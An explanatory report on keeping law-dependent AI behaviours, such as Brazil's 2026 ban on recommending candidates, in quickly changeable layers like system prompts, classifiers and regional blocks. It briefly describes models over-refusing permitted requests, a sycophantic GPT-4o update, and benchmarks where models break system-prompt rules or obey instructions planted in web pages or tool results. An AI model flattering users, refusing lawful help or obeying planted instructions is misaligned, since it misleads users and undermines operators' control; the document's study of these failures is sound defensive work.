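# AI behaviours that depend on local law, and why they are kept where they can be changed quickly

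## How an AI assistant's behaviour is set, and which parts can be changed quickly

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. One model usually serves people in many countries, while the laws on what the assistant may do differ between countries and change over time. Since March 2026, for example, Brazil has barred companies that offer AI assistants from recommending candidates or parties, even when a user asks for a recommendation. Most countries have no such rule. If a voter in São Paulo and a voter abroad both ask the same assistant "Who should I vote for?", a recommendation can therefore be lawful for the voter abroad but unlawful for the one in São Paulo.

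The Brazilian ban is in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the country's electoral court approved its AI rules on 2 March, ahead of general elections in October. A recommendation that was unremarkable in Brazil in February could therefore be forbidden by April.

An AI system's behaviour is law-dependent if the correct behaviour varies by place or date because of what the law requires or forbids. Examples are recommending a candidate, giving medical or legal advice, repeating a song lyric and naming a private person. The jurisdiction is the territory or authority whose law applies to a given use of the system. Providers and operators may each have to comply. A provider supplies the model or assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. An operator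 builds a service on it for its own users, as a newspaper might for its readers. How fast either can comply depends on which part of the system has to change.

### From the training run to the user's screen

Much of what shapes the answer to the São Paulo voter is set long before the voter types anything. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the provider runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model learns about Brazil, its parties and its politicians at this stage, up to the date when the training text ends. The weights are the same for every user of that model.

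Large commercial developers seldom publish how long pretraining takes. The Allen Institute for AI does, and it releases its models with the full record of how they were made. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining a model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. That count includes two short extra stages on more specialised text, but not the earlier research, in which the team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

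Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In this stage the model learns to answer questions, to decline some of them, and to adopt a particular manner. For example, Anthropic rewards Claude here for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). That training would shape the reply to both voters in the same way.

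Post-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about nine days, and the team later spent another 21 days on reinforcement learning for an improved version. Commercial developers also review models before release. OpenAI, for example, puts a candidate model through automated evaluations, hands-on testing and a trial with a small number of users. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each with new post-training.

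Late fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining and the main post-training, to change particular behaviours. It needs far less data than those earlier stages. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), one such run on a model of 4 billion weights used 9,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on four processors. Generating data for the project took longer, at three to five days for each size of model. Late fine-tuning produces either a new copy of the weights or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can attach or remove.

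Late fine-tuning is the earliest stage at which a developer can readily make a version for a single country. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a reported effort by OpenAI, working with the Abu Dhabi company G42, to further train an existing ChatGPT model for the United Arab Emirates. The aims include fluency in the local dialect and content restrictions that match Emirati law.

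The remaining stages do not change the model's weights. They belong to the policy layer, which covers any part of a deployed system that sets behaviour and can be changed without retraining the base model. (An adapter is a borderline case, since removing it leaves the base model as it was.) The best-known part is the system prompt, text from the developer or operator that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. System messages from the company outrank those of outside developers, which outrank those of users. One reason the company gives for having the system level, which bears directly on law, is that rules may need to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. If the model follows this ranking, an instruction not to recommend candidates,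 added to conversations with users in Brazil, should hold even when a voter insists.

The system may also fetch documents from the web or a database and give them to the model along with the question. These can supply facts missing from the model's training data. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give the new dates because its training data ended in April. Anthropic responded by making the cutoff clear in the system prompt and in an on-screen banner. By April 2026 it could rely on web search, which Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used on 92% and 95% of Anthropic's test questions about the American midterms. However, under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, the output of a tool has no authority by default. A web page containing Brazil's resolution would therefore inform the model, but the model would not have to comply unless a higher instruction told it to.

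A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the system can block, alter or reroute them. An input classifier checks the voter's question before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect likely violations of its election rules, which forbid, among other things, deceptive campaigns and misleading information about voting.

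Finally, product settings by region control what appears around the model's answer, or whether the feature is available at all. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil, but a voting-information service from the nonprofit Democracy Works for the United States only. The strictest setting is a regional block, which switches a feature off for users in a given territory. A provider that doubted its model would follow instructions could stop the assistant from answering questions about candidates for users in Brazil, without changing it elsewhere.

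### How long a change takes

OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that a system prompt can be changed faster than a model's weights. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and the new version was too flattering and agreeable. By Sunday the company had decided that this was unacceptable, and it edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was this quick because the old weights already behaved as the company wanted. If a new law or court ruling forbade something that every earlier version did, there would be no suitable version to restore, and changing the weights would take longer.

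| Stage | Who can change it | Rough time for a change | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Provider | Months. Ettinger and colleagues: about 47 days for the final run alone | Every user of the resulting model |
| Post-training | Provider | Weeks. Ettinger and colleagues: about 9 days, then 21 more for a better version | Every user of that version |
| Late fine-tuning | Provider, or an operator with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service | Hours of computation, days or weeks with data and testing. *Safety Mid-Training*: 1.5 hours for one run on a small model | Users whom the service sends to that version |
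| System prompt | Provider or operator | Hours. OpenAI: the same night | All users of a product, or a chosen group |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the source; provider or operator chooses the sources | Minutes to days, depending on the source (estimate) | Users whose question triggers a search |
| Input and output classifiers | Provider, or an operator that runs its own | Hours to days (estimate) | All traffic, or the part that the service sends through them |
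| Product settings by region | Provider or operator | Hours to a day for an existing switch (estimate) | Users in the chosen territory |

The three entries marked as estimates are inferences. Anthropic reports that it updates its classifiers regularly but doesn't say how long each change takes. Classifiers are often small models, so the retraining run in *Safety Mid-Training* is a fair guide. A policy-reading classifier receives the written rule each time it is used, so changing the rule only requires editing the text. For product settings, the nearest published evidence concerns a worldwide default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 February 2026 the company shortened one setting for how long a model reasons before it answers, and restored another the next day. A switch that works by country should be no slower if the feature already exists. Building the feature, or signing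 up a partner to supply the data, can take far longer.

The same release notes list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and 16 March 2026, so a provider that revises its models continually can release changes to the model itself less than a fortnight apart. A provider that can change a model's tone in a fortnight could perhaps train in a legal rule as quickly. But training schedules are not set by court dates, and providers run late even on rules they write themselves. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Model Spec for a point zero to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind its revisions.

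### A trained tendency and a written rule

The early and late stages differ in how widely their effects apply, as well as in how quickly they can be changed. The early stages produce dispositions, which are tendencies that are trained into the weights and appear across many situations without being prompted. The policy layer holds rules that apply only where someone has added them.

Instructions and training can both shape the same behaviour. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them while training its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality. The rewards applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit became a general disposition. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. In ChatGPT, the Nerdy personality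 produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the remaining third appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality.

OpenAI found the cause of the habit only after it had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5. It was too late to keep the habit out from the start, so the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model reads this rule from a policy layer, as text that applies to the product whose prompt contains it until someone deletes it. OpenAI also published a short command that lets Codex users remove the lines that mention goblins.

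OpenAI's account of its own mistake with a verbal tic is weak evidence about legal rules. Nobody there was trying to confine the goblins to one condition, whereas a team that wanted a model to refuse candidate recommendations only in Brazil could train it on plenty of examples from other countries where it should give them. Still, the episode shows how a behaviour trained under one condition can spread beyond it. Finding an unwanted habit in a model's 32 billion parameters is also much harder than deleting a line from a prompt.

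A system prompt has an effect only because post-training has trained the model to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a general requirement to avoid behaviours that violate laws at its highest level, which no message can override, while system messages, which rank lower, can supply the details that vary between users. Anthropic similarly divides its election work. It trains Claude to be even-handed with everyone and repeats this requirement in the system prompt of its consumer service, but it sets the banner that directs voters to official or nonpartisan information by country, with one for the United States and another planned for Brazil.

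OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the same preference as a general approach to serving many countries, in which the company keeps one global model and adapts it to local language and law. When the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it commits to marking the omission in each response and giving the reason. The practice is not uniform, because the reported Emirati version changes the model's weights.

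Developers usually keep behaviours that depend on place and date in the later stages, partly because those stages can be changed quickly and partly because a change to shared weights also affects users to whom the law doesn't apply. But a short run of late fine-tuning can be almost as quick as editing a prompt, and a prompt works only as well as the model follows it. The model's weights also don't contain the fact that a particular voter is in São Paulo, so a later part of the system has to supply it wherever the rule is stored. These points leave open what else explains the choice and whether the reasoning holds for every kind of law.

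## What makes a behaviour depend on law, place and date

An AI behaviour depends on local law if changing only the place or date, while the request and the role of the service stay the same, changes how the law treats the possible answers. Many correct answers vary between countries for other reasons. For example, an assistant should give the ambulance number 112 to someone in France and 119 to someone in Japan, but no law forbids it to mention the other number.

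### The definition

Let $f(q, p, d, r)$ be a function of a request $q$, a place $p$, a date $d$ and a role $r$. It gives every possible answer to the request one of three labels, according to the law in force: required, optional or forbidden. An "answer" here includes a refusal, and also anything attached to the reply, such as a notice. The behaviour is law-dependent if the labels differ between two places or two dates:

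$$f(q, p_1, d_1, r) \neq f(q, p_2, d_2, r)$$

An answer is allowed if it is either required or optional. The inequality holds if an answer is allowed in one case and forbidden in the other, or required in one and optional in the other. For the voter in São Paulo, $q$ is "Who should I vote for?", $p$ is Brazil and $r$ is a public AI assistant. The March 2026 ban changed the label for naming a candidate from optional to forbidden.

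The request is what the user asks for, and its purpose if that matters legally. Whether the user asks in Portuguese or English makes no difference. Asking for two lines of a song to discuss in a review may be a different request from asking for the whole song, because copyright law in many countries allows some quotation.

The place is the jurisdiction. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), this can depend on where the developer is as well as on where the user is, so $p$ may stand for several jurisdictions at once. An answer is then lawful only if none of them forbids it. If one jurisdiction requires what another forbids, no lawful answer exists and the provider may have to withdraw the feature. (How a service finds out where its user is raises separate difficulties.)

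Whether a behaviour is legal can depend on the hour. Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral bans publishing new AI-made content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, even if the content is properly labelled. For the first round on 4 October 2026, the ban ran from 1 to 5 October.

The role is the capacity in which the service answers, plus any other fact about it that changes its legal position. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 50* page notes an exemption for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. A police chatbot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods could therefore withhold the fact that it is an AI, while a shop's chatbot generally could not.

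A legal requirement can also depend on when a system came onto the market. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output so that machines can detect it, starting on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) describes a provisional agreement, reached that May, that gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Under those terms, an unmarked picture generated that September could be legal if it came from an older system but illegal if a newer system generated it in the same city on the same day.

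### What the definition leaves out

Facts about the law are easy to confuse with rules that bind the assistant. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. The guidance was wrong, but describing American tax law to a Canadian is not an offence. The assistant should behave the same way in both countries and state the tax rules that apply to the user. Its answers will differ because the rules differ. Brazil's ban, by contrast, forbids recommending a candidate, however accurate or well argued the recommendation is.

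Confusing the two can make an assistant needlessly cautious. The Model Spec includes a test case in which a user types "legal insider trading". A good reply explains that company insiders may trade their own company's shares if they follow the securities regulator's rules, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. Both kinds of law can also affect the same reply. A worker who asks whether a dismissal was lawful needs an answer based on the right country's employment law, and some countries also restrict who may give legal advice.

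Cultural taste is also separate from law. When OpenAI describes how it adapts its products to a country, it lists respect for local laws apart from cultural norms and values. In Estonia it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. Ignoring them would make it a worse tutor, but would not in itself make it unlawful. This distinction matters because OpenAI lets localisation override most of the Model Spec only where legal compliance calls for it. Local taste can change an answer's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of its facts.

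An operator may also restrict its assistant for business reasons. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its customer-service assistant not to offer free shipping, and the assistant turns down a customer who asks for it. This instruction could appear in the same system prompt as a legal rule, in similar wording, but the shop can cancel it whenever it likes, which it can't do with a statute.

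Almost every legal system forbids some conduct that the developer would refuse anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the rule against sexual content involving minors at its highest level, root, along with the general requirement not to break laws. But the section on complying with applicable laws is at the lower system level, which the company can adjust.

### The test of repeal

The function $f$ describes only the law. A developer may also refuse an answer in every country because of its own standards, whatever the local law. To tell whether a behaviour depends on a law, the developer can ask whether the assistant should behave differently if the legislature repealed that law tomorrow and nothing else changed. If it should, the behaviour needs a rule that someone can remove. Otherwise, the behaviour comes from the developer's own standards, which happen to agree with the law.

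OpenAI has promised to mark what local law makes the model leave out, but only where the omission goes beyond what the Model Spec would exclude anyway. OpenAI needs something close to this test to keep that promise, because someone has to decide whether each omission would remain without the law.

The test has two weaknesses. It gives a misleading yes for facts about the law, because an assistant should describe a tax differently after its repeal. The first check is therefore whether the law regulates the answer itself or only supplies its content. The test also depends on the developer's standards, so two developers can apply it to the same law and correctly reach different results.

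### Six hard cases

Quoting song lyrics is the clearest example of a behaviour that depends on law, place and date. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) uses a request for the full lyrics of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" as an example of a copyright violation. The words are harmless, so without copyright an assistant would have little reason to withhold them. Copyright also expires, and the date varies by country. Freddie Mercury, who wrote the song, died in 1991. A country that protects lyrics for 50 years after the writer's death would protect these until the end of 2041, and a country that uses 70 years would protect them until the end of 2061. An assistant could therefore recite the song in the first country twenty years before it could in the second.

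Refusing to make sexual images of real people depends little on local law. The resolution of Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral bars AI services from creating or altering photographs or videos that contain sex or nudity and involve a candidate. If a provider already refuses to make such images of any real person, repealing this clause would not change what its AI does. The clause does constrain a provider that allows them with the person's consent, because it has no exception for a candidate who agrees.

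Only some limits on voting advice depend on local law. Under the Model Spec, the assistant may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech is meant for a general audience. Brazil bans ranking candidates, suggesting them, or favouring them directly or indirectly, which appears to include writing such a speech. If the court lifted the ban, the assistant could again write the speech and rank candidates by criteria the user chooses. A developer that wants a neutral assistant would still not want it to announce its own favourite.

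The ban's limits are also uncertain. Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade's *Boca de IA* (2026), a Brazilian study of seven assistants, treated every ranking as forbidden, whatever the criteria, because there was no settled case law. On that reading, all seven broke the rule in at least some answers in May 2026, so assistants may not do what a law requires.

Only some requests involving Holocaust denial depend on local law. Public denial of the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, while the American constitution protects it from criminal punishment. An assistant should not claim in either country that the Holocaust did not happen, because the claim is false and would still be false if Germany repealed its law. The law matters more when a user asks for a denier's speech to post online. A developer that gives users a lot of freedom might let its assistant write the speech in the United States but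 not in Germany, while a developer that refuses hateful material everywhere would have it decline in both. A historian who wants a summary of the deniers' claims should get the same help in both countries, since German law makes exceptions for research and teaching.

The law can require an AI to disclose that it is one, which would otherwise be optional. Article 50, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, waives this duty if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If the European Union repealed the article, a developer that never lets its assistant pass itself off as human would still have it answer honestly when asked, but might drop the notice that greets everyone who opens a chat.

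Growing cannabis is the hardest of the six cases because the definition and the repeal test can give different results. Canada lets adults grow a few plants at home in most provinces, while Japan punishes unlicensed growing. A root rule in the Model Spec bars the assistant from giving detailed, actionable steps for "illicit" activities, and what counts as illicit can depend on local law. If Japan legalised home growing, the assistant should presumably start helping, so the behaviour passes the repeal test. But laws on growing mainly bind the grower. Many countries that punish growing still allow people to publish manuals on it, and in those countries $f$ would label the assistant's guide optional, as in Canada. The assistant's refusal there comes from a company policy that refers to the user's local law.

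In the first version of its Model Spec, in 2024, OpenAI told the assistant not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that this was not the law, at least in the United States. In the 2025 version, the section on applicable laws requires the assistant to keep its own conduct legal, but the rule on illicit steps still ties its answers to what the user may lawfully do. A developer could handle cannabis with a setting for each country, as it would handle Brazil's ban, but in places where only growing is an offence, it could also drop the cannabis rule without breaking the law.

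### Who bears the duty

Legal duties fall on people and companies, not on the assistant, and a statute has to identify who must comply. Brazil's ban applies to application providers that offer AI systems. It places no duty on the user, so a voter who asks "Who should I vote for?" does not break it.

The same resolution protects what voters say. The authorities may limit an identifiable voter's opinions online only if they offend the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spread facts known to be false. Messages that a person sends privately, or to a restricted group by consent, fall outside the rules on election propaganda. A neighbour may therefore generally write "Vote for her, she'll fix the hospitals" in a family chat, but an AI assistant may not. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, told the court that the ban was meant to prevent algorithmic interference in voters'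 decisions. That reason applies to an AI service with many users but not to a neighbour.

It is less clear who has the duty if a Brazilian newspaper builds a chatbot on a foreign company's model. The newspaper seems to have the duty because it offers the application to readers, but the wording doesn't settle whether the model's supplier has it too.

Other rules bind the person who publishes the assistant's output. Brazil's ban around polling day covers publishing, republishing and paid promotion. An assistant that made a labelled video of a candidate on 2 October 2026 would not have breached the ban by making it, but a campaign worker who posted it that day would have. The platform would then have had to remove the video immediately, on its own initiative or by court order.

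The EU's AI Act divides its transparency duties between providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system, which covers most operators. In the European Commission's summary, providers must tell people that they are interacting with an AI and must add machine-readable marks to its output. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, along with AI-written text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. A broadcaster that airs a deepfake must still tell viewers, even if the provider has put an invisible mark in the file. A newspaper can publish an AI-drafted article without a notice if an editor takes responsibility for it, but a website that posts the same text automatically, with no editor, must include one.

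According to the European Commission, providers must meet their duties before they put a system on the market, so they can't leave the marking to whoever uses the system later. Providers of open-source systems have the same duties, even if they have no contact with the people who download their models. Only the operator, however, can arrange an editor's review.

### Safety rules written as policies

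Some researchers who test AI systems write safety rules as explicit policies, so that a different country or organisation can substitute its own. Contreras describes safety as "a contextual and plural concept" that varies with the field of use, the law and the culture. He says expectations also change over time, as models become more capable and attackers adapt. He tested 20 commercial models against ten short policies, with 25 requests per policy, and the models' average scores ranged from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras developed the tool that wrote the requests and marked the answers, so the scores need independent confirmation.

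His policies also show how easily rules that depend on law get mixed up with rules that don't. The rule against assisting child abuse should stay even if the laws against it were repealed, but it is in the same list as rules on copyright and legal advice. The policy on illegal activities forbids supporting "any illegal activity" without naming a country, so a marker with only that text could not tell whether a guide to growing cannabis at home breaks it.

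*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to specifying the missing place. The researchers used a language model to extract rules, article by article, from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. For each rule they wrote pairs of closely matched requests, one breaking the rule and one complying with it. Five models then judged each item against the rule, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. "Safe" here means that a text complies with a given rule, and the larger of the two classifiers the researchers built takes a policy as input.

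Zhao and colleagues sort their rules by language, but language doesn't reliably show where a user is. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students often ask questions in the language they find most comfortable, regardless of which country's rules they need.

Keeping such a rule set up to date would mean repeating the extraction whenever a regulator changes the text. Zhao and colleagues reran their extraction five times in five languages, and on average 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. This stability is encouraging, but the reruns all used the same unamended documents, so they did not test whether the method catches a change in the law.

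## How system prompts, classifiers and regional blocks carry a legal rule

Once someone has worked out what a law requires, the provider has to put the rule into a form that some part of the system can apply. For example, Brazil's ban on recommending candidates can be reduced to one line, "Do not rank candidates for users in Brazil."

That line is too short to apply. It needs a scope (whose conversations and which elections), the forbidden conduct, a start date, an end date, any exceptions, and a fallback message for users who ask for something the rule forbids. Ordinary program code can settle some of these with certainty, for example by checking whether the end date has passed. Others require a judgement about language, such as whether "Which of these two would be better for nurses?" is a request for a ranking. System prompts, classifiers and regional blocks differ mainly in how much they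 leave to a model's judgement.

### A rule in the system prompt

A provider could add a paragraph like this illustrative one to its system prompt:

> For users in Brazil, from 2 March to 31 October 2026, do not rank, recommend or favour any candidate or party in a Brazilian election, even if the user asks you to or supplies the criteria. You may say who is standing, describe their published positions and explain how to vote. If the user wants a recommendation, reply: "Brazil's election rules don't allow me to rank or recommend candidates. I can set out what each of them proposes."

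The start date is the day the electoral court approved its rules. The end date is an assumption that leaves room for a runoff on 25 October.

In this form, the model has to apply the whole rule itself, including checking the date and the user's country. Leaving the scope and dates to code is safer. The service then adds the paragraph only to conversations it places in Brazil and stops adding it on 1 November, so the model can't misread the first line and deny a voter in Portugal a lawful answer.

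Developers already use system prompts for election facts that go out of date. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer service. The one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 gave the result of the 2024 American presidential election, with an instruction not to mention it unless it was relevant. A legal rule can also be written as a fact with a condition attached.

The company must also choose what the fallback message does. Prem and Kshirsagar, of Princeton University, compared AI companies' policies for the 2026 American midterms, without testing whether the assistants follow them, and found four ways of responding to election questions. The assistant can include facts from a trusted source, give neutral information, send the user to an outside source, or refuse. In Brazil all four could comply with the ban if the answer does not favour anyone, but a bare refusal would give the voter much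 less information than a neutral account of the candidates' proposals.

### How reliably models follow the prompt

When a voter in São Paulo asks for a ranking, the request conflicts with the system prompt, probably without the voter knowing it. *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer, measured how often models resolve such conflicts correctly. It paired system prompts containing restrictions, such as a forbidden topic or word, with user requests that challenged them. Across 32 model configurations, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of these tests on average, so they broke the restriction in roughly one test in six or seven.

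Results varied widely between configurations, from 32.9% to 97.8% on a combined score that also covers conflicts with instructions planted in documents and tool results. A provider's choice of model may therefore matter more than how it words the rule. Few of the restrictions tested resemble an election rule. Each test also has only one user message, so the figures don't show what happens when a voter asks again.

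McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the restriction. The plainest version states it once, a stricter one adds an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, and the strictest adds a set refusal. Stricter wording helped some models but not others. Some requests were indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was forbidden. In an election, a voter might similarly ask which candidate's tax plan would suit a family with two children, without mentioning ranking.

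*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) identifies three points where a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering, can fail. The written reasoning may omit or misstate the rule. It may include the rule but put the user's request first. Or it may resolve the conflict correctly, but the final answer still breaks the rule. These failures probably need different remedies. A shorter prompt might help a model that overlooks the rule, while one that reasons correctly but answers wrongly needs a separate check on its output. The mix of failures varied widely across the three models tested, and also with the task and the length of the text.

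A provider may have rules for dozens of countries, and putting them all into every conversation would probably make the model follow each one less reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer and the instructions more complex.

Exceptions make the problem worse. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and asked which of the policy's rules the conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. When added exceptions and conditional rules brought the average to about 29 rules, the figure fell to 35.3%. The scoring is harsh, since each conversation breaks about six rules and one mistake counts as a failure. Judging a conversation also differs from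 obeying a rule while writing a reply. But in both cases the model has to work out which clauses apply, and the Brazilian paragraph also contains an exception.

Training can make a model better at following written settings. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposes training one model to obey "safety configs", plain descriptions of allowed and forbidden content that the provider puts in the system prompt. One of the test configs is for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that doesn't allow alcoholic drinks in its stories. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, a model without this training wrote about cold beer and wine, even though it had the config and five worked examples. The model with the training wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

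The paper's scoring method suits legal rules because it gives unnecessary refusals no credit and penalises violations. A judge rates each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the rating counts as positive if the answer complies with the written settings and negative if it doesn't. A useful, neutral comparison of Brazilian candidates might score 0.9, an equally useful ranking −0.9, and a refusal 0. Giving GPT-4o mini the written settings lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222. The special training gave substantially better results than prompting alone. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The design is still relevant because it trains the model to follow settings in general, while the settings themselves stay in text that the provider can edit.

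Under this design, the operator's safety specialists write the config, the provider reviews it and changes it where necessary, and end users receive only the adapted model. A legal rule could go through the same steps, with a local lawyer writing the text.

A provider that uses other models to check compliance should be careful about what it asks them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers. When the system prompt and the user's request conflicted, these graders tended to choose the answer that pleased the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of these conflicts, most did significantly worse than random guessing. Such a grader would reward the assistant for ranking Brazil's candidates. Asking only whether an answer breaks the written rule would probably be more reliable than asking which answer is better.

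### Fetching a rule only when it is needed

A provider can store its rules in a database, labelled by country, topic and date, and send only the relevant ones with each conversation. For example, when a small model or a search step detects that a message concerns an election, code checks whether an election rule applies in the user's country that day and, if so, adds it to the system message. The same lookup can supply facts, such as the date of a runoff.

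The paragraph belongs in the system message because tool output has no authority under OpenAI's ranking of instructions. Search results could also include a web page about a candidate that contains instructions to praise that candidate. In the *IH-Benchmark* tests, when tool results contained conflicting instructions, models kept to the user's task only 69.6% of the time on average. They followed a system prompt over a conflicting user request much more often.

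*SafePyramid* offers indirect evidence that fetching only the relevant rule helps. In a second version of the test, models received one rule at a time, with the related clauses already gathered. On policies with exceptions, the share of exactly right answers rose from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5, and from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI built for this kind of checking. On policies made up of independent rules, however, GPT-5.5's share fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. Selecting rules seems to help most where they interact.

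A working service has to identify which clauses belong together, which the benchmark's designers already knew. If the database stores the Brazilian ban separately from its exception, the service may fetch only the ban, and the assistant may then refuse to say which candidates are standing. The lookup can also miss an indirect question. "Who would be best for small businesses?" doesn't mention an election, and if the search step finds no match, the main model never receives the rule.

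### Classifiers with fixed categories

An output classifier can catch a ranking that the main model produced in spite of its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build a traditional classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labelling them safe or unsafe under a policy, and training the classifier to tell the two groups apart, without giving it the policy itself.

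Most of the Brazilian rule therefore cannot be stored in such a classifier, which would contain one learned category, perhaps named "voting recommendation". The country, the dates and the fallback message would be in the code around it. The exception for neutral information would work only to the extent that the training examples included enough neutral answers labelled "safe". If a court later held that some kinds of comparison were lawful, the developer would have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

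These classifiers run quickly, need little compute and are accurate when trained on enough data. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat its policy-reading models. Collecting the examples is slow, but a language model can write them. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) generated examples from a written policy of allowed and disallowed behaviour, then trained a separate small classifier on at most 5,000 of them. The researchers work for DynamoAI, which sells this kind of protection, and they built four of the eleven benchmarks on which they report beating much larger models. If the method works as described, a provider could have a Brazilian election classifier within days.

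A classifier trained for general safety is unlikely to cover a local rule. *BabelSafe*, a test set that Zhao and colleagues built from regulatory texts, covers 13 language settings and contains about 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing. Its simplest requests break a rule fairly openly, while its refined requests put the same aim into professional or bureaucratic language. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, caught 44% of the simplest violations and 4% of the refined ones. OpenAI's general moderation service caught 1% of the simplest and none of the refined. General classifiers have no category for many of these violations, such as skipping a required human review, so the low scores reflect a gap in coverage more than poor workmanship.

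### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-reading classifier, as *SingGuard* (2026) describes it, returns a decision of safe or unsafe, the title of the rule that was broken, and optionally the reasoning. The title is useful in practice because the service can use it to choose the right fallback message and to record which law caused the block. For the Brazilian rule, the developer might write:

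> BR-ELECTIONS. This rule applies to the assistant's replies to users in Brazil from 2 March to 31 October 2026.
> Violation: the reply ranks, recommends or favours a candidate or party in a Brazilian election, even by criteria the user chose.
> Not a violation: the reply lists all candidates alphabetically, reports their published positions, or explains how to vote.
> If the reply violates the rule, return "BR-ELECTIONS". The service will replace the reply with the rule's fallback message.

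This draft soon needs more clauses. For example, it does not specify whether the assistant may report an opinion poll, which ranks candidates.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions of 120 and 20 billion weights, is a classifier that judges text against a written policy, and anyone can download it. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to judge each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, succeeded on 52.2%, GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%, and the larger model before its special training on 32.5%.

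A classifier that gets every policy right on fewer than 50% of texts can still be much more accurate on each policy. If ten policies applied and errors on each were independent, a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each policy would be right on all ten for only 48% of texts. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy remains unknown.

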